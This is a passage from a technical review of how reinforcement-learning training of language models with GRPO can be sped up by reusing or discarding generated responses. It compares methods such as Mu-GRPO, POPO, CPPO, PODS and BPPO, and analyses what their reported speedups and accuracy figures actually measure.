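| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 20.5 / 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% | 23.7 / 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% | 61.9 / 51.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 58.2 / 25.9 |

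Mu-GRPO saved the most time on Qwen3-8B, the one model where it lost accuracy. Bulk generation may not explain all of that saving, because M2PO, an earlier method for stale data, used the same four stages but took 49.7 hours. M2PO nearly matched GRPO's accuracy on this model. Each score is the best of about 20 checkpoints, chosen on the test benchmarks, so a decline late in training would not show.

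Ordinary clipping slows GRPO's learning at 1,024 updates, because more tokens cross the clipping limits as the policy drifts. When Tian and colleagues widened the limits to 0 and 5, the model learned quickly but later collapsed. With a lower limit of 0, updates can keep reducing the probability of tokens in wrong answers indefinitely.

The damage came from the text *after* these suppressed tokens. If a token in a wrong answer has become 10,000 times less likely, the current policy would almost never reach the text that follows, so a correction that included $R_{t-1}$ would make the later updates negligible. GRPO uses only each later token's own ratio, which may still be close to 1, and keeps reducing that token's probability at full strength. Removing only the suppressed tokens from the update didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the later ones did. Mu-GRPO drops a whole response from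 an update if its advantage is negative and any of its token ratios is below 0.0001. This removed 0.2–4% of tokens on average.

With these safeguards, fresh responses made little difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 48.0% with four stages, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with one, where the untrained model had written every response. In another test on a fixed set of responses, 1,259 updates on small batches gave 44.2% and 157 updates on large batches gave 41.9%. Smaller batches therefore also allow more updates from the same responses without repeating any.

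### Several updates on the same batch

*When to Stop Reusing* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested up to four updates on each batch. In every combination of model and task profiled, repeated updates sped up learning at first, but performance then fell sharply. The fall coincided with a sudden change in the output layer's weights, while the other layers changed smoothly.

Miao and colleagues blame tokens that were very unlikely when they were sampled. If such a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.002, its probability ratio is 20. Clipping removes its gradient if the advantage is positive. If the advantage is negative, GRPO's objective keeps the unclipped term, so the gradient is 20 times its normal size. The output layer receives this gradient directly, while earlier layers receive a weakened version.

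They also prove that the output layer's gradient $G$ satisfies

$$\|G\|^2 \le c\,(1 + \hat\chi^2)$$

where $\hat\chi^2$ is the average of $\rho^2 - 1$ over the tokens, and $c$ depends on the largest advantages and activations in the batch. If $c$ stays steady, a large enough gradient implies that the policy has drifted. A small gradient doesn't rule drift out, because the contributions of many tokens can cancel.

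Dynamic gradient gating compares each change in $\|G\|^2$ with the previous 20 changes. If the change from a repeated update exceeds their mean by more than $\tau$ standard deviations, the software discards that update and generates a new batch. On mathematics, GRPO with one update per batch needed 2.64 times as many responses as this method to reach the same accuracy with Qwen3-4B, and 2.93 times as many with Qwen2.5-7B. Training with the method was only 1.45 and 1.37 times as fast, because each batch took about twice as long to process. On three agent tasks, the method used 50–65% fewer responses and took 24–53% less time.

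The gate probably stops reuse often. If the changes followed a normal distribution, 46%, 31% and 16% of ordinary updates would exceed the thresholds used, $\tau = 0.1$, 0.5 and 1.0 respectively. With $\tau = 0.5$, a batch would then serve about 2.5 updates on average. Gated reuse beat a fixed two, three or four updates per batch. Comparing it with random stopping at the same rate would show how much of the benefit comes from the warning signal.

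### Age or repetition?

The two studies don't conflict, because one tested old responses and the other tested repeated ones:

| | Tian and colleagues | Miao and colleagues, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per response | 1 | up to 4 |
| Greatest age | 1,023 updates | 3 updates |
| Responses per update | 256 | 8,192 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Clipping | limits of 0 and 5, with whole responses dropped | ordinary |

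The learning rates are the same, so the nominal step size doesn't explain the different outcomes. The age of the responses alone is unlikely to have caused the decline under repetition, because the standard GRPO runs in the Mu-GRPO study also used responses up to three updates old, with no reported decline. The larger batches should have made repetition safer, since their gradients are less noisy. Clipping does matter for very old data, where the ordinary limits held learning back and wider limits led to collapse without a further safeguard.

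Reusing the same batch is therefore the most likely cause. Miao and colleagues found no surge in the output layer over a full training run with one update per batch, which suggests that the number of updates is not the cause. Neither study ran a direct test, which would compare four updates on one batch with one update on each of four equally large batches from the same policy.

### Filling gaps with stored groups

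Replay methods store responses and add them to later batches. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents POPO (group prioritised off-policy optimisation), which replaces each zero-signal group with the most recent mixed group in storage. DAPO replaces zero-signal groups by generating more responses.

POPO's correction involves three policies: $\pi_\beta$ wrote the stored response, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy at the start of the current step, and $\pi_\theta$ is the one being updated. Each stored token contributes

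$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_\beta}\,\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

Suppose a token in a correct response had a probability of 0.20 when the model wrote it and has 0.30 at the start of the step. Its ratio relative to $\pi_\beta$ is already 1.5, so clipping that ratio would remove the gradient before the first update. POPO instead gives the token a weight of 1.5 and lets its probability rise from 0.30 to 0.36. It still corrects each token separately, so it leaves out $R_{t-1}$.

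| Model and task | GRPO | DAPO | POPO | Responses (DAPO / POPO) | Hours (DAPO / POPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 53.8% | 55.1% | 55.1% | – | 30 / 16 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, mathematics | 61.7% | 63.2% | 63.3% | – | 55 / 34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, number puzzles | 51.6% | 61.5% | 60.4% | 877,000 / 205,000 | 5.6 / 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, geometry | 44.9% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 1,438,000 / 492,000 | 11.2 / 6.8 |

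POPO used 23% as many responses as DAPO on the puzzles and 34% as many on geometry, with slightly lower accuracy. It also reuses responses more than its design suggests. If a fraction $m$ of new groups is mixed, each mixed group is used in an average of $1/m$ updates. Under GRPO, $m was typically below 0.5$, so at a similar rate POPO would use each mixed group more than twice on average.

On the puzzles, the model collapsed when Mao and colleagues treated stored groups of responses as newly generated, and also when they drew groups at random from a store ten times the batch size. This model improved from 1.5% to about 60%, so its policy must have changed quickly, and even fairly recent responses may have been very different from what it would write after further updates.

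Measuring drift directly would allow for such differences. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) runs the current policy over stored groups and blocks those that have drifted past a threshold. Storing 8,192 responses with their probabilities and advantages takes only about 448 MiB of ordinary memory, but the extra forward passes slow training. When Mao and colleagues chose groups by measured drift instead of choosing the most recent ones, accuracy was similar, but training took 4.8 hours instead of 3.2.

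### Replaying single responses

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, store individual responses and reuse those with large absolute advantages more often. In a group of eight with one success, the success is 2.6 times as likely to be reused as each failure. Each batch keeps all its fresh responses from groups with both successes and failures, and adds half as many stored ones. The researchers delete stored responses after ten steps.

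The method limits bias without removing it. It clips ratios relative to the policy that generated each response, but it doesn't recalculate old advantages or correct for favouring large ones. It also replays successful responses without the failed ones from their group, so the part of the gradient that successes and failures share no longer cancels.

Over three runs each, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 11.2% to 11.8% for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 15.9% to 16.5% at 1.7 billion, and from 27.8% to 29.4% at 4 billion. The largest gain is the least certain, because the results at that size varied by about two points between runs. A single run at 8 billion parameters showed no gain.

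Raising the age limit from 10 to 60 steps lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 16.6% to 15.3%, below plain GRPO's. With a 4-billion-parameter model, two simpler replay schemes also did worse than GRPO.

This kind of replay adds computation to the update but doesn't change the amount of generation per step. When Yoo and colleagues compared the 4-billion-parameter runs at equal update computation, replay scored 0.75 points higher on four competition benchmarks, after training on 14% fewer prompts.

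### Rewriting only the end

*RPO* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses only the start of a response. The method, partial reasoning optimisation, stores one response per prompt. When the prompt comes up again, it cuts a random number of tokens from the end of the stored response, and the model writes a new ending for each member of the group. With cuts of up to 800 tokens, a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model generated 382 tokens per response instead of 2,690.

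RPO rewrites the endings of stored responses. Yao and colleagues describe partial rollouts, which instead pause unfinished responses and resume them in a later generation phase. Both methods produce responses that combine text from different versions of the policy.

Since every response in an RPO group has the same opening and the advantages sum to zero, the gradient for the opening mostly cancels, and the model mainly learns how to finish a response. By itself, the method lowered average accuracy from 49.1% to 47.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 65.6% to 63.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model, leaving the larger model below its untrained score. Adding a reward for shorter correct answers raised accuracy to 51.7% and 67.8%, respectively. The same reward lowered accuracy under plain GRPO.

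Yi and colleagues report that training took 8.4 hours instead of 77.3 for the smaller model and 23.5 instead of 84.5 for the larger. Only one of their eight GPUs generated responses, which made generation unusually slow and probably inflated the speedup. The accuracy tests used a different limit on the cuts, half the length of the shortest response in the group.

### Reuse and redundant responses

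A second update on the same batch moves the model further without using any new data. If the steps are small, the gradient hardly changes between them, so two updates on one batch are much like one update with twice the learning rate. Updating once on each of two fresh batches would move the model just as far, but the random errors in the two gradients would partly cancel. Miao and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, so some of the gain from gated reuse could come from larger effective steps.

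Redundancy should make the returns from repeated updates shrink faster. Suppose one update on eight near-identical correct responses makes their tokens 5% more likely. After four such updates, the tokens' probability ratios exceed the clipping limit of 1.2, and the tokens no longer contribute gradients. If the eight responses had unrelated gradients, each update would raise their tokens' probabilities by only an eighth as much, and the tokens would take about 30 updates to reach the limit. There would be more left to learn from these responses, but much of it could be noise specific to them.

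None of these reuse studies relates the benefit of repetition to gradient similarity, so this prediction has not been tested directly. Indirect evidence is consistent with diminishing returns. Miao and colleagues found only marginal differences between limits of four, six and eight updates per batch, although their gate would often have stopped the updates before they reached the limit. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), doubling the share of replayed groups in GRPO from 0.25 to 0.50 changed six scores on two small Qwen3.5 models by an average of only 0.3 points.

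## How much training time do these methods save?

Papers on discarding responses report speedups from 1.7-fold to more than eight-fold, but the larger figures come partly from making fewer updates. With groups of 16 responses and the same number of updates, BPPO trained 3.3 times as fast as GRPO on GSM8K and about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast on two other tasks. Savings are probably smaller still when responses run to tens of thousands of tokens and generation takes most of the time.

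### What the headline figures measure

A speedup can refer to one training step, to one pass through the training data (an epoch), or to the time a model needs to reach a given accuracy. The 1.8-fold figure for AERO and the 1.6-fold figure for NAT describe single steps. The main figures for the methods that discard responses describe epochs or target accuracies:

| Method and task | Speedup | Measured over | Model | Tokens per response | GPUs |
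|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO, GSM8K | 8.32 | one epoch | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | up to 1,024 | two with 80 GB |
| CPPO, MATH | 3.51 | one epoch | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | up to 1,024 | four with 80 GB |
| PODS, six set-ups | 1.7–3.0 | time to 99% of GRPO's peak accuracy | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, 3B to 7B | up to 1,024 or 2,048 | one L40S, eight H100s or eight A100s |
| BPPO, GSM8K | 5.90 | one epoch | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 263 on average | one H100 |
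| BPPO, MATH | 6.08 | one epoch | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 375 on average | four H100s |
| BPPO, Geo3K (geometry with images) | 3.86 | one epoch | Qwen3-VL-4B | 3,050 on average | four H100s |

The averages are for GRPO. CPPO kept one response in 16 for its GSM8K figure and two in 16 for its MATH figure. Keeping two on GSM8K gave a 4.89-fold speedup.

Time per epoch doesn't measure how much the model learned in that epoch. Gholipour and colleagues recommend reporting the training time needed to reach each of several accuracy levels, since a method can lead early in training and fall behind later. A single target close to the baseline's peak is unreliable because accuracy curves are nearly flat there, and a lead of half a point can look like a large saving in time.

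The PODS figures also combine two gains, learning more from each step and spending less time on each update. In the four single-GPU set-ups, Xu and colleagues generated two to eight times as many responses per prompt for PODS as for GRPO, so PODS must have learned more from each step to finish sooner. The 3.0-fold result comes from the set-up with the weakest baseline, where GRPO used groups of eight and PODS chose 16 responses from 64. In the two set-ups with eight GPUs, both methods generated 512 responses per prompt. GRPO trained on all of them and PODS on 128, and PODS was 1.7 times as fast. These two results come closest to measuring the time saved by a smaller update, although 512 is far above the usual group size.

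Every speedup also depends on how fast the baseline is. Plain GRPO took Lin and colleagues 13.0 GPU-hours and Zhao and colleagues 3.3 GPU-hours to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K for one epoch with groups of 16. Lin and colleagues cut their time to 2.7 GPU-hours with CPPO, keeping two responses per group. This was nearly a five-fold speedup, but only slightly faster than Zhao and colleagues' plain GRPO. The two teams used different software, Open R1 and veRL, and perhaps different GPUs. Repeated runs of the same baseline can also vary a lot. Over three GRPO runs on GSM8K with groups of eight, the standard deviation of the training time was 19% of the average.

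### Refilling the batch

CPPO and BPPO both fill the space left by discarded responses with responses to more prompts. Suppose the GPUs have room for 128 responses in an update. GRPO uses that room for 16 responses to each of eight prompts. If only two responses per prompt are kept, those eight prompts take up 16 places, and batch refilling gives the other 112 to responses to 56 more prompts. Each update then covers 64 prompts, so an epoch of 7,500 prompts takes 118 updates instead of 938.

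With two responses kept per prompt, the number of updates falls by a factor of $G/2$, which is 4 for groups of 8, 8 for groups of 16 and 16 for groups of 32. (BPPO also drops zero-signal groups. Its published algorithm doesn't replace them, so some places stay empty.)

Refilling saves time by reducing the number of steps in an epoch. It doesn't reduce the number of responses the model generates, because every prompt still gets a full group. But some parts of each step take almost the same time whatever the batch size, such as waiting for the longest response and copying the new parameters to the generation software. Larger batches also make generation more efficient.

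When Lin and colleagues discarded half of each group on MATH, training became 1.23 times as fast without refilling and 1.65 times as fast with it. The effect of fewer steps is even clearer in the BPPO runs on MATH, where an epoch with refilling took 2,788 seconds with groups of 8 and 2,041 seconds with groups of 32. The second run was faster despite generating four times as many responses, because it needed only a quarter as many steps.

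### The same number of updates

Zhao and colleagues also ran BPPO without refilling, so that it made the same number of updates as GRPO. With groups of 16, this matched-step comparison gave much smaller speedups:

| Task | Speedup with refilling | Speedup with matched steps | Accuracy: GRPO | Accuracy: refilling | Accuracy: matched steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.90 | 3.28 | 76.6% | 75.9% | 76.1% |
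| MATH | 6.08 | 1.51 | 46.0% | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Geo3K | 2.73 | 1.35 | 48.9% | 48.9% | 51.9% |

Over the same number of training steps, BPPO cut training time by 70% on GSM8K, 34% on MATH and 26% on Geo3K. The MATH and Geo3K savings are roughly consistent with the update phase taking between a quarter and two-fifths of each step. The GSM8K run used one GPU and the others used four, so its larger saving may be due as much to the hardware as to the task.

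Nearly all of the matched-step saving came from training on fewer responses. The prefix rule saved little on its own. On MATH, adding it to pair selection raised the matched-step speedup only from 1.45× to 1.51×.

GRPO could use larger batches too, and the fairest comparison would give both methods the same number of prompts per update. The existing timings allow a rough estimate. On MATH, GRPO took 4,256 seconds longer than BPPO with matched steps. If larger batches left this difference unchanged, GRPO would take about 6,300 seconds, compared with 2,079 for BPPO. BPPO would then be about 3.0 times as fast on MATH, 5.1 times on GSM8K and 1.7 times on Geo3K. For the same number of updates, BPPO is therefore between 1.5 and 3 times as fast on MATH, depending on the batch size, compared with the headline figure of six times.

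Discarding more responses saves little once the update is small. Zhang and colleagues tried this with AERO, which already trains on fewer than five responses per prompt on average. They dropped surplus correct responses from prompts that the model solved at least half the time. Time per step went from 19.1 to 19.0 minutes, and accuracy fell from 34.5% to 33.2%.

### Accuracy with groups of 32

With groups of 32, refilling reduces the number of updates 16-fold, and accuracy falls on both text-only tasks:

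| Task | GRPO | CPPO, refilling | BPPO, refilling | BPPO, matched steps | BPPO speedup (refilling / matched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.96% | 73.64% | 73.84% | 77.48% | 8.80 / 5.60 |
| MATH | 46.07% | 45.28% | 44.76% | 48.16% | 8.70 / 1.76 |
| Geo3K | 49.34% | 49.56% | 49.85% | 50.16% | 2.08 / 1.56 |

As in the earlier runs on the shortest pair, accuracy on GSM8K fell with fewer updates, not with fewer retained responses. CPPO probably lost accuracy for the same reason, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test it with matched steps. They don't report the spread between runs for the matched-step results, but the 3.6-point gap on GSM8K is more than three times the standard deviation of the runs with refilling.

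A larger learning rate, like the one Wu and colleagues used for groups of two, might recover some of the lost accuracy. Zhao and colleagues appear to have kept the rate at $10^{-6}$ throughout, so with refilling the model took a sixteenth as many steps of about the same size. Until someone tries a larger rate with BPPO, the 8.8-fold speedup on GSM8K reduces accuracy by about three points, while the 5.6-fold speedup doesn't reduce it.

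### Savings from shorter responses

BPPO also saves time because the model learns to write shorter responses, which speed up both generation and the update. With groups of 16 and refilling, the average response was 44% shorter than with GRPO on GSM8K, 51% on MATH and 46% on Geo3K.

The tests of different pairs on GSM8K give an idea of the size of this effect, because every run kept two responses in 16:

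| Pair (correct, incorrect) | Average length in tokens | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Longest, shortest | 493 | 3,630 s |
| Longest, longest | 297 | 2,847 s |
| Random, random | 248 | 2,637 s |
| Shortest, shortest | 159 | 2,270 s |
| Shortest, longest | 117 | 1,870 s |

Choosing the shortest pair instead of a random one cut training time by 14%. The run with the lowest time per epoch in the table also had the worst accuracy, which collapsed to 40%, so time alone is not enough to compare the methods.

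The effect was smaller on the other tasks. On MATH, training on the shortest pair gave responses less than half as long as CPPO's (193 tokens versus 414), but took only 7% less time. On Geo3K, it took 3% less time. Each step must wait for its longest response, and halving the average length does not necessarily shorten the longest responses much.

Developers can also shorten responses without discarding any. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, penalises a response in proportion to how much longer it is than the shortest correct response in its group, up to a cap. One stated reason is that long responses slow generation. GRPO with such a penalty would be a better baseline for BPPO than plain GRPO, because both methods could then shorten responses.

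### Fewer responses for more prompts

The simplest alternative to discarding responses is to generate fewer of them. Ordinary GRPO could use groups of two or four responses, fill the batch with more prompts, and retune the learning rate. None of the three papers compares its selection rule with this alternative at equal training time, although Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more prompts with fewer responses each might bring similar gains.

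Lin and colleagues compared CPPO, which generates 16 responses and keeps $k$, with GRPO that generates only $k$, using the same number of prompts per step. CPPO was consistently more accurate. This shows that choosing from a larger pool helps, but CPPO also generated several times as many responses, so GRPO could have trained on more prompts in the same time.

A simple calculation suggests that generating two responses for each of eight prompts would be competitive with generating 16 for one prompt and selecting a correct and an incorrect one. At a success rate of 0.25, the group of 16 yields one such pair 99% of the time, while the eight groups of two yield an average of three pairs, each for a different prompt. Even at a success rate of 0.02, the small groups yield an average of 0.31 pairs and the large group 0.28. Selection therefore makes most sense where updates take much longer than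 generation, or where prompts are scarce.

Wu and colleagues found that training with groups of two took about a fifth as long as training with groups of 16. This roughly fivefold speedup is close to the 4.89-fold speedup of CPPO and the 5.90-fold speedup of BPPO on GSM8K, and it requires no rule for selecting responses. The studies used different models, data and batch sizes, so the comparison doesn't establish which approach is better.

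*RAGEN-2* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It fixes the total at 128 responses per step while varying the number of prompts and the number of responses to each. Dropping the groups of same-prompt responses with the least variation in reward cut the time per step by 26–41%. With at least four responses per prompt, this filtering matched or beat a baseline of 128 prompts with one response each. The experiment filters whole groups, so it doesn't test selecting responses within a group.

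### Longer responses and larger models

Most of the evidence comes from models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The largest model in the BPPO study was Qwen3-14B. On GSM8K, BPPO with refilling trained it 5.2 times as fast as GRPO and reached 93.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for GRPO. This result is encouraging for larger models, but GSM8K needs only short answers.

Speedups varied more when Zhao and colleagues combined BPPO with other algorithms. Adding it to DAPO made training Qwen3-8B 2.9 times as fast on GSM8K and 2.1 times as fast on MATH. These gains were smaller probably partly because DAPO already discards zero-signal groups. Adding BPPO to GSPO made training a distilled 7-billion-parameter model 5.7 times as fast on GSM8K and 3.0 times as fast on MATH, but accuracy on MATH fell by 1.9 points. All of these runs used refilling, and none has a matched-step version.

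Response length is a bigger obstacle to saving time than model size. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a limit of 81,920 tokens per response. In the first stage, the median response had about 17,600 tokens, nearly 50 times the average for GRPO in the BPPO runs on MATH. Keeping two responses in 16 would cut the update time to about an eighth. The whole step would then be 1.25 times as fast if the update takes 23% of it, as in the 14-billion-parameter profile described earlier, or 1.78 times as fast if the update takes half. Zhao and colleagues warn that generation may take most of the time when responses are long.

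Refilling is also less attractive in such a run. The ZAYA1-8B recipe uses 128 prompts with 16 responses each, or 2,048 responses per mini-batch. Keeping two responses per prompt and refilling the mini-batch to 2,048 would require 1,024 prompts and 16,384 generated responses. At the median length, that is about 290 million tokens before each update. The data for the first stage's 232 steps would then provide only 29. Batches this large probably use the GPUs well already, so refilling would remove less waste.

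Tool calling is the most promising exception, because its outputs are short and updates take most of the time. Liu and colleagues combined the PODS selection rule with a filter that skips prompts the model fully solved in recent epochs. Training reached comparable accuracy 1.7 times as fast on single-turn tasks and 2.6 times as fast on multi-turn ones. Only about 20% of prompts gave any learning signal, so the filter may account for much of the gain, but Liu and colleagues didn't time the two changes separately. Gholipour and colleagues count 29 methods with a measured gain in learning efficiency, only six of which had been tested on interactive tasks of this kind.

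### What developers of large models discard

Reports on models trained in 2026 more often describe discarding whole groups than discarding individual responses from mixed groups. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes filtering out zero-signal groups and replacing them, as DAPO does. Training uses either 16 responses for each of 24 problems or 8 for each of 384, with up to 65,536 generated tokens per response.

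*Rufus-Air* goes further by over-sampling prompts fourfold and keeping only groups whose average reward is above 0 and no higher than 0.8. The stated reason for the upper limit is that groups with nearly all responses correct have a negligible gradient. This is an exaggeration under standard GRPO, where a group with 14 correct responses in 16 has a multiplier of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split. The rule makes the update more informative but requires extra generation, so it makes sense only if the developers can spare the compute to generate responses they won't use.

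*GLM-5* (2026) reports groups of 32 in reasoning training. For stability, its software excludes tokens from the update if their probabilities differ by more than a factor of two between the generation and training software. These exclusions save little computation because they are scattered. For agent tasks, the team reuses the probabilities recorded during generation instead of running a separate pass through the old policy. By the earlier count of operations, this removes about a fifth of the arithmetic per token while keeping every response.

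*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes infrastructure that supports training on sequences of up to a million tokens. The infrastructure saves memory by loading each token's data only when needed and releasing it after use, and pruning responses is not among the listed techniques. When generation is interrupted, the software saves unfinished responses and resumes them later, because restarting them would favour short responses, which are more likely to finish before the next interruption. DeepSeek's engineers treat this bias towards short responses as an error, but BPPO introduces it deliberately.
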